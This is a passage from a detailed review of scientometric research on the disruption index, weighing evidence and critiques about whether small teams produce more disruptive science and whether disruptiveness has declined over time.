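Little-cited papers cannot explain the whole pattern. Wu and colleagues sorted papers into six groups by citation count and found that disruption fell faster with team size in the more highly cited groups. Highly cited papers by small teams were the most disruptive of all, and those by large teams were the most developmental. This is some of the best evidence in the study, because a score based on hundreds of citations depends much less on any one author's choice of references.

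They also looked at 877 papers that had won their authors a Nobel Prize. Disruptive papers by teams of three or fewer were nearly three times as common among these as among other papers from the same journals. This is relevant to the suspicion that small teams score well only on unimportant work. But the comparison covers 1902 to 2009, and journals publish far more now than a century ago, so the other papers are probably more recent on average, which would give them larger teams. Huang and Xie matched papers by field and decade and found that prizewinning papers averaged 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for the others.

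### Older sources and slower recognition

Solo authors and small teams also drew on older and less highly cited papers than large teams did. Among solo papers, 7.2% were in the 5% of papers with the oldest references, compared with 1.6% of ten-author papers. The average difference in the age of references was modest. For papers published in 2010, the researchers' fitted curve implies that a ten-person team's references were about 15% younger than a solo author's.

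Wu and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how teams search for ideas, with small teams drawing on older work. The pattern is useful evidence about citing behaviour, but it isn't independent of the disruption result. Because famous references pull D toward zero, a team that cites less popular sources has a better chance of a high D, even if its ideas are no more original.

The researchers measured delays in recognition with the Sleeping Beauty index from *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015). The index is high for papers that attract a late burst of citations, zero for papers whose yearly citations rise at a steady rate, and negative for papers that become popular early and then fade. The average percentile on this index was twice as high for teams of one or two as for teams of ten.

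Small teams' lower citation counts could have explained some of this, so the researchers also compared 95,474 papers with 200 to 300 citations each. Papers by small teams still gained their citations later and over a longer period.

Disruptive papers in general followed a similar pattern. Among 166,310 papers published in 1970, those with higher disruption percentiles had fewer citations during the first ten years but more after thirty. Disruptive papers were also more likely than developmental ones to end up among the least-cited 10%, and this changed little over time. In *Small Teams Think Deep*, his account of the research, Wu writes that citations to small teams last longer, "if at all". *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (2025) similarly reports that papers drawing on independent sources of knowledge were more disruptive whatever the size of the team, but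 received fewer citations and later recognition.

Because of this delay, an assessment of research after five years will miss part of what small teams achieve. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue in *Team size and its negative impact on the disruption index* that small teams need a decade or more to show their full contribution, and that a short citation window can make large teams look more disruptive than they are.

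Wu and colleagues also suggest that large teams eventually take up the ideas of small ones. They followed 2,640 papers by teams of three or fewer that were both very highly cited and very slow to gain recognition. Over time, a growing share of the citations to these papers came from teams of more than three. That fits the idea, but the share would have risen anyway, because the proportion of all papers written by teams of three or fewer fell from 91% in 1954 to 37% in 2014.

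### Rival explanations

Small teams might score higher for reasons unrelated to their size. Lin, Li and Wu list thirteen checks from the 2019 study, and the table below groups the main ones by the explanation each was meant to rule out.

| Rival explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small teams are more common in fields or journals with high scores | Compared papers within fields and within 10,907 journals | D fell with team size in about 90% of disciplines and 86% of journals |
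| Teams grew over the same decades in which scores fell | Analysed each period separately | Decline in every period |
| Small teams choose different topics | Controlled for field, and for the wording of titles and abstracts | Decline remained |
| Small teams write more theory | Separated papers with figures from papers without | Decline in both groups |
| Small teams write more review articles | Separated reviews from the papers they cite | Decline in both groups |
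| Large teams cite their own work more | Removed self-citations | Decline remained |
| The result depends on the citation window | Used windows from 5 to 40 years | Decline in every window |
| The result depends on the formula | Tried other versions of the index, including one without N_R | Decline in every version |
| Different kinds of people join small teams | Compared papers by the same author | Most of the decline remained |

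The comparison within journals is one of the stronger checks, because papers in the same journal usually share a subject and citing habits. The test for theory is crude, because it covers only 4,258 papers from arXiv and assumes that a paper without figures is theoretical.

The share of self-citations rose with team size, from 2.9% of citations to solo papers to 12.3% for three authors and about 30% for teams of fifty or more. Researchers who cite their own earlier paper are likely to cite its sources again, which would add to N_B and lower the scores of large teams. Excluding self-citations did not eliminate the decline in disruption scores with team size.

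Engineering and computer science were the only consistent exceptions to the pattern. Wu and colleagues attribute this to their Web of Science data, which included only journal articles, while researchers in both fields publish much of their work at conferences. They may well be right, but the missing conference papers mean the study offers little direct evidence about computer science, which includes most AI research.

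In similar checks on patents and software, disruption fell with team size within the seven most common patent classes and the seven most popular programming languages. It also fell with team size among 21,261 patents belonging to the five companies with the most patents. These inventors all worked for very large organisations, so employer size cannot explain why the smaller teams scored higher.

The thirteen checks do not include reference count. Larger teams cite more works, and the later reanalyses that dispute the finding focus on this omission.

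### The same author in different teams

The most important of these checks uses author fixed effects to compare papers by the same person. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues used about two million papers by 88,863 researchers with Google Scholar profiles. Across all researchers, D was 0.00027 lower for each additional team member. With author fixed effects, the difference was 0.00018, about two-thirds as large. Adding controls for topic reduced it to 0.00017, or 63% of the original.

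For the *Nature* version, the researchers repeated the comparison on a much larger set of papers from Web of Science, controlling for publication year and field. They reported that "most of the effect" occurs within individuals, but gave no fraction in the main text. The larger sample required an algorithm to match papers to people. When the researchers tested it on authors with verified identities, its precision was 78%, so roughly a fifth of its matches were wrong. They also acknowledge that it works better for people in large teams because it uses co-authors' names as clues.

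From this, Wu and colleagues concluded that the larger part of the difference "appears to emerge as a consequence of team size itself". This goes further than the evidence allows, because author fixed effects can't account for differences between one person's projects. In the preprint, they more carefully attributed only "part" of the difference to team size and acknowledged that the topic controls might miss detailed differences between an author's projects. Two-thirds is best understood as the share that lasting differences between researchers don't explain, and the share that team size causes could be much smaller.

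### The authors' conclusions and the popular version

Wu and colleagues concluded that science needs both small and large teams and that policy should support a range of sizes. They did not argue that developmental work is worth less. They gave the scholars in their survey Ketterle's Nobel-winning paper as an example of a developmental paper, partly to show that such papers can be important. Wu later wrote with Lin and Yang, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), that development is "no less important than disruption".

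*Small teams disrupt* (2026), a blog post, describes how people on grant panels and conference stages still repeat a simpler version of the finding whenever someone argues that science has grown too big for bold work. This version came from the University of Chicago and the researchers themselves as well as from journalists. UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* said that smaller teams produce "more innovative research", and quoted Evans comparing the work of big teams to "blockbuster sequels". Dashun Wang, one of the study's three authors, wrote a Scientific American article with Jeanne Brett that advised readers to keep their teams small. Wu wrote in his own account that he feels innovation "is not about scaling up team size".

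All of these pieces also contain more balanced statements, or come from people who made such statements elsewhere. Brett and Wang call large teams indispensable for solving problems, and note that more than 1,000 researchers worked on the LIGO experiment, which detected gravitational waves. The university's release says both small and large teams are essential. Jason Owen-Smith, who helped create the index, told The Scientist that science needs a combination of the two.

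Some of the study's other results favor larger teams, which received more citations. Up to about ten authors, larger teams also drew on more unusual combinations of journals, a common measure of novelty, although each additional author raised novelty by less than the one before. Beyond that size, novelty dropped sharply, to below the level of solo authors. Within the range of team sizes that covers the great majority of papers, larger teams were therefore somewhat more novel by this measure but less disruptive.

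Wu and colleagues found that among government-funded papers, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. This is the result that matters most to funders, but it has received much less attention. They examined 477,702 papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged money from major government funders in the United States, Europe, China, Germany or Japan. The average funded paper was at the 31st percentile for disruptiveness.

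The researchers suggest several possible reasons. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, applicants may write safe proposals because they expect this, or small teams may feel bound to follow the plan that won them the grant. The data can't distinguish between these, and funded projects may also differ from unfunded ones in other ways. But the researchers warned that direct sponsorship of small groups "may not be enough to preserve its benefits". A funder who divided the same budget among more small groups, but chose and supervised them in the usual way, might not get more disruptive work.

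## Whether the team-size effect survives correction

Several groups have tried to correct the 2019 finding for the length of reference lists, and they disagree about whether large teams are then more or less disruptive than small ones. The researchers who kept the disruption index (D) as their measure agree much more about the size of the effect, because nearly all of their corrected effects are small.

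### Controlling for references and citations

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the regressions in the 2019 study suffered from omitted-variable bias because they left out reference count. Reference count is related to both team size and measured disruptiveness, so omitting it makes its influence look like an effect of team size. It rises with team size partly because more people have earlier work of their own to cite.

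Petersen and colleagues took ready-made disruption scores (D), based on five years of citations, for 7.8 million journal articles from 1995 to 2015. Each had between 10 and 200 references and no more than 25 authors. They compared each article with others from the same journal and year, and adjusted for its reference and citation counts. The relationship between D and team size was slightly negative at first but turned positive at eight or more co-authors. The whole effect was 0.09 of a standard deviation, which they regard as noise that policymakers can ignore.

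Their explanation covers more than team size. Other researchers have reported that D falls over time and with a scientist's productivity, citation counts and the distance between co-authors. Those three have grown over the decades along with reference lists, and Petersen and colleagues conjecture that anything that grows over time will appear to reduce D. That is a good reason to distrust comparisons that pool many years, but it can't fully explain the team-size effect, since Wu and colleagues found the decline within each period they examined.

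Yiling Lin, Linzhuo Li and Lingfei Wu replied in *Team size and its negative impact on the disruption index* that the positive result comes from the five-year citation window, which misses much of the late recognition that small teams receive. To test this, they fitted an earlier, simpler model from Petersen's group to 1.9 million papers from six different years. They counted citations up to 2020, so papers from 2019 had a one-year window and papers from 1995 a 25-year one. With a five-year window, they reproduced the positive effect. The turning point came at ten years, and over longer windows larger teams again had lower disruption scores.

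This test has a weakness, because the papers with long windows are also the older papers. Lin, Li and Wu therefore scored 676,831 papers from a single year, 2005, over both a short and a long window, and found the same reversal. This is much better evidence because both runs use the same papers. They describe the long window as twenty years, but it was probably closer to fifteen, because their other citation counts stop in 2020. Fifteen years is still well past the turning point.

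The positive effect in these studies appears when analysts combine a short window with controls for references and citations. A short window alone doesn't produce it. Wu and colleagues found the decline with a five-year window in 2019, and Huang and Xie, who think large teams are more disruptive, also found the decline in unadjusted scores with a window of only two years.

### Running 320 versions of the analysis

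Each of these results depends on the choice of index, window, controls and sample. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every reasonable combination of these choices and examine the full spread of results. Christian Leibel and Lutz Bornmann applied this method to the team-size dispute.

They first dealt with missing references. Of 8.6 million Web of Science papers from 2000 to 2005, they kept the 187,103 whose references were all in the database. Further exclusions, such as papers with fewer than ten references, left 108,322. These papers have unusually complete records, but about 95% of them come from the natural sciences and medicine.

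Leibel and Bornmann used five versions of the index, from the original D to DI5, and four citation windows. They also ran each model with and without citation counts, reference counts, extreme outliers and author fixed effects, for a total of 320 models (5 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2).

The two conflicting results came from the same data. The 2019 model gave a change of −0.024 standard deviations per additional author, while the Petersen model gave +0.006. Of the 320 models, 222 gave a significantly negative effect, 38 gave a significantly positive one, and 60 were inconclusive. The table shows how much some of the choices moved the estimate on average.

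| Choice | Average change in the effect per added author, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Use DI5 instead of D | +0.0077 |
| Add author fixed effects | −0.0075 |
| Add citation counts | +0.0049 |
| Count citations up to 2023 instead of for five years | +0.0017 |
| Add reference counts | +0.0013 |

Reference counts, which are central to the dispute, made little difference here. Longer windows made the effect slightly less negative on average, which is the opposite of what Lin, Li and Wu found. Three-quarters of the 320 models lack at least one of the two controls in their test, so this doesn't refute them, but it suggests that the citation window explains less of the disagreement than they thought.

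Leibel and Bornmann then discarded models without author fixed effects, which cannot separate the effect of a team from the kind of person who joins it. They also discarded models without citation counts, which leave in some citation inflation, and models with a five-year window, which is too short for slowly recognised work. Of the 60 remaining models, 58 gave a significant negative effect and none gave a significant positive one. The average effect was −0.009 standard deviations per added author, and the estimates ranged from almost zero to −0.015. The estimate closest to zero came from the original D with a ten-year window, at the turning point that Lin's group had identified.

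These numbers are from the preprint. The journal version of March 2026 uses 180 equally plausible models instead of 60. According to LMU's notice, its main conclusion is that small teams do score higher, but that the difference varies a lot between models and is too small to justify far-reaching policy recommendations.

In the models with author fixed effects, a paper appears once for each of its authors in the sample. This makes the estimates look more precise than they are, so the tests somewhat overstate statistical significance. Leibel and Bornmann acknowledge this and put more weight on the size of the effect than on its significance.

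On the average estimate, going from two authors to seven lowers a paper's score by about 5% of a standard deviation. More than three-quarters of the papers in the sample have two to seven authors. The steepest of the 60 models gives a drop of only 8%. By comparison, an author at the 90th percentile for disruptiveness differs from the median author by 30% of a standard deviation. The identity of a paper's authors is therefore a better predictor of its score than the size of the team.

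One standard deviation of D in this sample is about 0.014, so the average effect is roughly 0.00012 per added author. In their 2017 preprint, Wu and colleagues found 0.00018 after adding author fixed effects. These estimates are fairly close, given how different the samples are. Much of the argument is about whether an effect of this size matters.

The standard deviation is an imperfect unit for measuring effects on D, however, because the few scores far from zero inflate it. An effect that looks negligible in standard deviations could still accompany a large change in the share of papers with the highest scores. A funder hoping for rare breakthroughs should care more about the sixfold gap between solo and ten-author papers at the top of the 2019 data than about the average, but Wu and colleagues didn't adjust that gap for reference count.

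### When adjusting for references goes too far

Adding reference count to a model can remove part of the team-size effect the analyst wants to measure.

Suppose large teams have long reference lists because each member adds a few of their own papers, and these extra references lower D without making the work less disruptive. In that case reference count is a confounder, and the analyst should adjust for it.

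If small teams more often pursue ideas with few predecessors, they have less to cite, and a short reference list is part of how their work becomes disruptive. Reference count would then be a mediator, a step on the path from team size to disruptiveness, and adjusting for it would hide a real advantage of small teams. Leibel and Bornmann give the example of Jorge Hirsch's 2005 paper on the h-index, a measure of a scientist's output and citations. The paper started a new line of research and cited only six works.

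Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and citation data alone can't separate them. Leibel and Bornmann leave the question open, so only half of their 60 models adjust for reference count. The choice has little effect on the sign, since at least 29 of those 30 models still give a significant negative effect.

Their adjustment for citation counts is easier to question. They consider citations a confounder and adjust for them in all 60 models. But a paper collects citations after the team has written it, so its citations cannot have influenced the team's size. If large teams get more citations because they are large, adjusting for citations may also remove part of the effect of team size. In the full set of 320 models, leaving out citation counts made the effect more negative on average.

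### The case that large teams are more disruptive

Huang and Xie make a stronger claim than Petersen's group did. In an October 2026 paper, they argue that the small-team advantage is mostly an artefact of how D works, and that a better measure reverses it. They used the same 47 million papers as in their counts of team size.

They first show how much D varies with reference count. On average, papers with very few references have positive scores. The average falls below zero at about 11 references, reaches its lowest point at about 30, and then moves back toward zero. The drop from the highest to the lowest point is 0.0165, about seven times the difference the 2017 preprint implies between solo authors and ten-person teams.

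To find out how much of this drop is mechanical, Huang and Xie made ten artificial networks by shuffling the real citations. Each paper kept almost exactly the same number of references and citations, but these now linked it to random papers, so its score could not reflect disruption. D still fell by 0.0141, or 85% of the drop in the real network. This is strong evidence that short reference lists raise D whatever the content of the paper. The length of the list doesn't explain everything, since average D in the shuffled networks never went below zero. Real papers get negative scores because later authors cite them together with their sources.

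The next step in the argument is that larger teams have longer reference lists. The averages in their supplement show a more complicated picture.

| Decade | One author | Two | Four | Seven | Ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 20.6 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 19.1 | 18.5 |
| 1980s | 24.7 | 21.9 | 20.1 | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| 1990s | 28.0 | 26.2 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 27.9 |
| 2000s | 32.9 | 30.4 | 27.9 | 30.4 | 34.8 |
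| 2010s | 35.8 | 35.4 | 34.7 | 37.8 | 43.1 |

From the 1970s to the 1990s, solo papers had more references on average than papers by teams of any size. Teams of six or more clearly overtook them only in the 2010s. Huang and Xie report a positive trend across all decades combined and acknowledge that it need not hold in each one.

Their argument can still hold despite this, because averages hide how reference counts are distributed. Solo papers include many with very short reference lists as well as some with very long ones, and D is highest for those with short lists. But then the problem is mainly with papers that have few references, which an analyst can leave out. Petersen's group and Leibel and Bornmann both required at least ten references, which may be why reference counts mattered so little in the multiverse analysis. Huang and Xie chose a minimum of five because a minimum of ten would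 have removed about a quarter of the otherwise eligible papers.

### Reference balancing

Huang and Xie corrected for reference count while keeping D. For each team size above one, they removed references at random until the distribution of reference-list lengths matched that of solo papers, then recalculated D. They repeated this twelve times and averaged the results. In the main test, on papers published before 1990, D fell with team size before the deletions but rose with it afterward, in every citation window from two years to the longest possible. Samples that ran into later decades gave similar results.

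The method behind this striking reversal has a serious problem. A solo paper with 12 references keeps all of them, while a team's paper with 30 might keep a random 12. Later papers that cite the team's paper and any of the 18 deleted references, but none of the remaining 12, now count as citing the team's paper alone, which raises its D. Larger teams tend to lose more references, so this artificial increase is likely to grow with team size.

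Huang and Xie recognise that deletion raises D, so they compare only the direction of the slope before and after deletion. That isn't enough if the amount of deletion depends on team size, because the slope will change too. They call the exercise a diagnostic and not a causal test, which is fair. Comparing real papers with the same number of references would avoid the problem.

### Scoring a paper against one reference at a time

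Their other solution is a new measure, the one-reference index (1D). The calculation takes a focal paper and one of its references, *r*, and sorts later papers into those that cite the focal paper but not *r* (F), those that cite both (B), and those that cite *r* but not the focal paper (R). The score for that pair has the same form as D:

score for *r* = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

1D is the average of these scores over all the paper's references. Huang and Xie estimated it from 30 random draws per paper to save computing time. One famous reference can dominate the calculation of D, but it affects only one of the scores averaged in 1D, so citing more works carries no cumulative penalty.

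Average 1D rose from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. The increase appeared in each of the four broad areas of science examined and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. An increase of 0.06 would be about 0.4 of a standard deviation, far more than anyone in this debate has found with the corrected D. However, the caption of a supplementary figure gives the increase as only 0.019, which would be about an eighth of a standard deviation. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain even when measured by 1D.

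Huang and Xie needed evidence that 1D measures disruption better than D does. They collected six lists of celebrated work and tested how well each index distinguishes the papers on each list from about 41 million others. They report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen celebrated paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect separation, and anything below 0.5 means that the celebrated papers usually score lower.

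| List | Papers tested | AUC of D | AUC of 1D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthrough of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

1D is far better than D at picking out celebrated papers, but this does not show that it measures disruption better, because many celebrated papers are developmental. Most of the *Science* breakthroughs, for instance, answered known questions in line with existing theory, so a measure that separates disruption from development should give some of them low scores. Huang and Xie accept that recognition can also reflect influence, importance or the habits of award committees.

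Another concern is that prizewinning papers usually have very high citation counts, so any measure that rises with citations would do well on this test. Huang and Xie found that reference count alone, with AUCs between 0.31 and 0.65, could not match 1D. They did not report the same check for citation counts, which are a much more likely explanation for 1D's performance.

### Why 1D favours highly cited papers

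Later in October 2026, Lin and Wu replied with a new co-author, Lulin Yang, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. The most important part of Lin and colleagues' reply is a short piece of algebra. Suppose a focal paper has N citations. Of the papers that cite it, *a* also cite the reference *r*, while another *b* papers cite *r* but not the focal paper. Then F is N − *a*, B is *a* and R is *b*, so the score becomes

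score for *r* = (N − 2*a*) / (N + *b*)

The score is negative only if *a* is more than half of N, and *a* can't be larger than the number of citations to *r*. So a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the focal paper can't produce a negative score, however much the focal paper depends on it.

If a focal paper has 200 citations and one of its references has 50, that reference adds a score between 0.5 and 0.8 to the average, however much the two sets of citing papers overlap. In the most developmental case, all 50 papers that cite the reference also cite the focal paper, so *a* is 50, *b* is 0, and the score is (200 − 100)/200 = 0.5. If none of the 50 cites the focal paper, the score is 200/250 = 0.8.

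If the focal paper instead has only 20 citations, all from papers that also cite the same reference, the score is (20 − 40)/(20 + 30) = −0.4. The focal paper is tied as closely as possible to its source in both cases, but its score falls from 0.5 to −0.4 when it has fewer citations.

The same algebra sets a lower limit for the whole index, because the score for each reference is at least 1 − 2C/N, where C is the number of citations to that reference. Averaged over the reference list, this means that a paper with 2,000 citations whose references average 200 citations each has a 1D of at least 0.8. This limit probably explains much of the index's success with prizewinning papers.

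Lin and colleagues add that most reference lists contain a few highly cited works and many rarely cited ones. Each reference counts equally in the average, so the rarely cited works can outweigh the highly cited ones, and a list with more of them tends to score higher. Huang and Xie themselves report that average 1D rises with reference count across much of the range.

Larger teams get more citations, and the largest teams in recent decades also have the longest reference lists. Both would raise 1D even if team size had no effect on disruptiveness. The main team-size result, the comparison of 0.19 with 0.25, adjusts for neither, so it doesn't establish that large teams are more disruptive.

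### The Bose–Einstein example

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Bose–Einstein condensate paper by Ketterle's group. Anderson and colleagues had already made a condensate from rubidium atoms a few months earlier. Ketterle's group made one from sodium that was more than a hundred times larger, which helped to establish the phenomenon but did not replace the earlier discovery. The Ketterle paper's scores against four of its references differ widely.

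| Reference | Citations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues: the first condensate, in rubidium | More than 5,000 | −0.59 |
| Bradley and colleagues: parallel work in lithium | More than 2,000 | −0.04 |
| Petrich and colleagues: a magnetic trap | About 350 | +0.89 |
| Adams and colleagues: an optical trap | About 150 | +0.96 |

The paper's D is −0.55 in this dataset, which reflects its close connection with the rubidium experiment. Its 1D is +0.61, more than twice the average Huang and Xie found for the largest teams, so on their measure a paper that confirmed and extended another group's discovery looks highly disruptive.

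A different way of averaging might avoid this. Huang and Xie also define a version of 1D that gives more weight to highly cited references, although their reported results use equal weights. For just the four references in the table, the average is about 0.3 with equal weights and about −0.3 when weighted by the rounded citation counts. The choice of weights can therefore change whether a paper looks disruptive or developmental, so a team-size comparison using the weighted version would be useful.

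One paper could be an exception, so Lin and colleagues calculated both indices for 511 Nobel-winning papers. D was negative for 107 of them, and 1D was positive for 106 of those 107. 1D therefore almost never labels a Nobel paper developmental, but this doesn't show that D classified the other 106 correctly, because the test uses D itself to decide which papers are developmental. The condensate paper is more persuasive because its history is known independently of any index. Similar case histories for a few dozen of the others would make the argument much stronger.

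They also reran the AUC test with 50,000 ordinary papers. D scored 0.78 and 1D scored 0.97. Using the absolute value of D raised its AUC to 0.89, so more than half of the gap came from Nobel papers with strongly negative D scores. Nobel papers are three to six times as likely as ordinary papers to be strongly developmental, and more than ten times as likely to be highly disruptive.

### Does D depend on the reference list?

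The two sides both used OpenAlex but disagree about whether D depends on the length of a paper's reference list. Huang and Xie say that D falls steeply as reference lists get longer. Lin and colleagues examined 9.4 million journal articles from 1900 to 2015 and report that, among papers with the same number of authors, D does not vary systematically with the length of the list.

The contradiction may be smaller than it seems. In Huang and Xie's data, D falls until about 30 references and then moves back toward zero, so it depends on reference count even though it has no consistent trend. Leibel and Bornmann reported a similar pattern in their earlier review. The samples also differ, since Lin and colleagues used only journal articles, while Huang and Xie included other kinds of publication, which may have unusually short reference lists. The results from the shuffled networks are hard to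 dismiss, so the claim that D has no systematic dependence on reference count is probably too strong. But most of the distortion seems to affect papers with short reference lists.

Comparing papers with reference lists of the same, reasonably long length should therefore avoid most of the problem. Lin and colleagues took papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references and calculated what share of the papers from each team size fell in the bottom 5% of D, which contains the most developmental papers. The share was larger for teams than for solo authors, and largest for teams of ten or more. Unlike reference balancing, this test leaves every reference list intact.

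This test supports the 2019 claim that large teams develop, but not the claim that small teams disrupt, because large teams could have more papers at both ends of the scale. Suppose that 8% of large-team papers were among the most developmental 5% and 8% were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 4% of solo papers in each case. Large teams would then pass this test while also producing more than their share of highly disruptive work. This is plausible, because papers with more citations tend to have scores further from zero in either direction, and large teams get more citations.

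The adjusted averages don't settle this either. In Lin, Li and Wu's long-window regressions and most of the plausible models in the multiverse analysis, larger teams have a lower average score. But an average can fall because large teams write more strongly developmental papers, even if they write just as many disruptive ones. Counting how many papers from each team size reach the top 5% of D, among papers with 20, 30 and 40 references, would answer the question more directly, but Lin and colleagues reported only the bottom 5%.

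## Whether science is becoming less disruptive

Short reference lists cause most of the distortion in D. They are more common in older records, partly because authors used to cite less and partly because databases miss more of older papers' references. Comparing 1950 with 2010 is therefore riskier than comparing small and large teams in the same year. But the best-known result from the index is a comparison over time. Park, Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents had become much less disruptive over several decades. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, more than 300 media outlets covered the study, and it informed US congressional hearings and White House speeches.

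### The fall in average disruptiveness

Park, Leahey and Funk scored 24.7 million papers from Web of Science, published between 1945 and 2010, and 3.9 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2010. They repeated the analysis on about 20 million papers from four other databases, which brings the total to the 45 million that news reports usually mention. They counted citations for five years after publication.

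Average D fell in every broad field. The table shows the fields with the smallest and largest percentage falls.

| Field | Average D at the start | Average D in 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science papers | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Physical science papers | 0.36 (1945) | 0 | 100% |
| Computer and communications patents | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Drug and medical patents | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 | 91.5% |

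The starting values are suspiciously high. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 with the same five-year window, and the Nobel-winning papers in the 2019 study averaged only 0.10 with a longer window. It's hard to believe that the average social science paper of 1945 displaced earlier work almost as thoroughly as Watson and Crick's did.

Most of the fall came early. After about 1980 the decline was smaller in the life and physical sciences, and patents' scores seemed to level off between 2000 and 2005. The researchers also found a decline among Nobel-winning papers and papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, so they doubted that falling quality was the cause. They suggested instead that scientists and inventors were drawing on a narrower range of earlier work. Over time, authors cited less diverse sources, more of their own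 work, and older work, and all three habits were associated with lower scores. The researchers recommended giving scientists more time to read widely, through sabbaticals and grants that support a person's career instead of a single project.

Changes in the language of titles also suggest that science and technology are becoming less disruptive. The ratio of different words to total words in titles fell by between 76.5% and 88% for papers and between 32.5% and 81% for patents, depending on the field. Pairs of words in titles were also increasingly likely to have appeared together before. Among the most common verbs, "produce", "form" and "prepare" gave way to "improve", "enhance" and "increase".

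Changes in vocabulary are valuable evidence because missing references can't explain them. But the ratio of different words to total words usually falls as the amount of text grows. A hundred thousand chemistry titles will repeat more of their words than a hundred titles will, even if the chemists are equally inventive. This objection applies less to the changes in verbs, though fashions in titles also change for reasons unrelated to discovery.

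### A falling average and a steady count

Average scores fell, but the number of highly disruptive papers and patents hardly changed. Park, Leahey and Funk divided positive scores into four bands and found that the yearly counts in the three bands above 0.25 were nearly flat. The fields that produced these works changed considerably.

These two results are compatible because the number of papers grew. Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers in one year, of which 100 score 0.5 and the rest score zero. Its average D is 0.005. If the field later publishes 80,000 papers a year and still produces 100 that score 0.5, the average falls by almost 90%, to about 0.0006, although the field produces as much highly disruptive work as before. Growth on this scale is realistic. Petersen and colleagues use an annual growth rate of 3.3% for scientific publishing, which compounds to about eightfold over 65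 years.

A steady count of highly disruptive papers could be bad news, since a great deal of extra research produced no more of them. It could also mean that the extra papers were mostly useful developmental work. Park, Leahey and Funk raised another possibility, a fixed "carrying capacity" for disruptive work. If scientists can absorb only a certain number of major changes in direction each year, paying for more papers won't produce more such changes.

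The steady count is also uncertain, because the top band (0.75 to 1) includes works that score exactly 1, and most of the later dispute concerns those works.

### Nearly a million hidden papers

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that the histograms in the 2023 study left out 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a D of exactly 1, because a bug in the plotting software had silently dropped the highest value. But Park, Leahey and Funk had included these works when they calculated the averages.

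Most works with a D of 1 seem to be zero-reference records, which get the maximum score as soon as anyone cites them. Holst and colleagues could not identify the zero-reference Web of Science papers from the 2023 study's public files, so they relied partly on SciSciNet for papers.

| Check | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of works at D = 1 with no recorded references | 97% (SciSciNet) | 78% |
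| Sampled zero-reference records whose original document does list references | 93 of 100 (SciSciNet) | 98 of 100 |
| Variation in D that the 2023 regression explains | 15% (SciSciNet) | 10% |
| The same, after adding a marker for zero-reference records | 95% (SciSciNet) | 52% |
| Decline after removing works at D = 1 | Almost disappears | Much smaller |

The share of records with no listed references shrank over time. Holst and colleagues concluded that the measured decline in disruptiveness mainly reflects improvements in the databases.

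The 2023 study's tests for problems of this kind included a regression that adjusted for the number of references. But the adjustment assumed that D changes smoothly with reference count, while a cited paper's score jumps to 1 when its last recorded reference disappears. The marker that Holst and colleagues added allows for this jump, which is why the model fits much better with it.

Another test compared the real citation network with ten randomly rewired copies, similar to the shuffled networks that Huang and Xie made later. A record with no references still had none after rewiring, so it still scored 1. Holst and colleagues showed that average D fell in the random networks almost exactly as it did in the real one, so such a fall can occur without any change in how scientists respond to new ideas.

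### The exchange in *Nature*

*Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026, almost three years after Holst and colleagues submitted it, according to VUB, the Brussels university where most of them work. In the preprint's title, they had called dataset artefacts "the hidden drivers" of the decline. The published title is much more cautious: *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. VUB's announcement is closer in tone to the preprint. It quotes Vincent Ginis, who led the work, as saying that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. Ginis added that the correction shows the 2023 study is not a reliable basis for saying science is becoming less groundbreaking, but doesn't show that science is becoming more so.

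Park, Leahey and Funk replied in the same issue. They had set out their case in a preprint, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), in which they challenged the critics' data and argued that the decline remains even after the critics' correction.

The complaint about data is partly convincing. Works with a D of 1 make up 23.1% of the critics' SciSciNet sample but only 4.3% of the Web of Science sample. SciSciNet includes editorials, news items and book reviews, which usually cite nothing, and the humanities, where nearly 70% of records list no references. The original study excluded both. According to INSEAD, one in five items in the critics' sample is not research, and these items include obituaries and children's books.

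Park and colleagues also found 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked by hand in Web of Science, which had properly recorded the references of 45. The 2023 study had excluded the other three, two because they weren't in English and one because it wasn't research. The finding that 93 of the 100 papers do have references is therefore strong evidence that references are missing from SciSciNet, but very weak evidence that they are missing from Web of Science, the database used for the original result.

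This doesn't make the original curve reliable, however. The 972,161 papers missing from the histogram were in the Web of Science data, and when Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared there too. Checking a hundred of those papers by hand would be far more informative than the SciSciNet sample.

Park and colleagues also defend including works without references. They argue that some pioneering inventions have no predecessors to cite, and name several early biotechnology patents, including one on monoclonal antibodies. This is a fair objection to deleting every record without references, but it can justify keeping only the works that really cite nothing. Holst and colleagues found just two such patents in their sample of 100.

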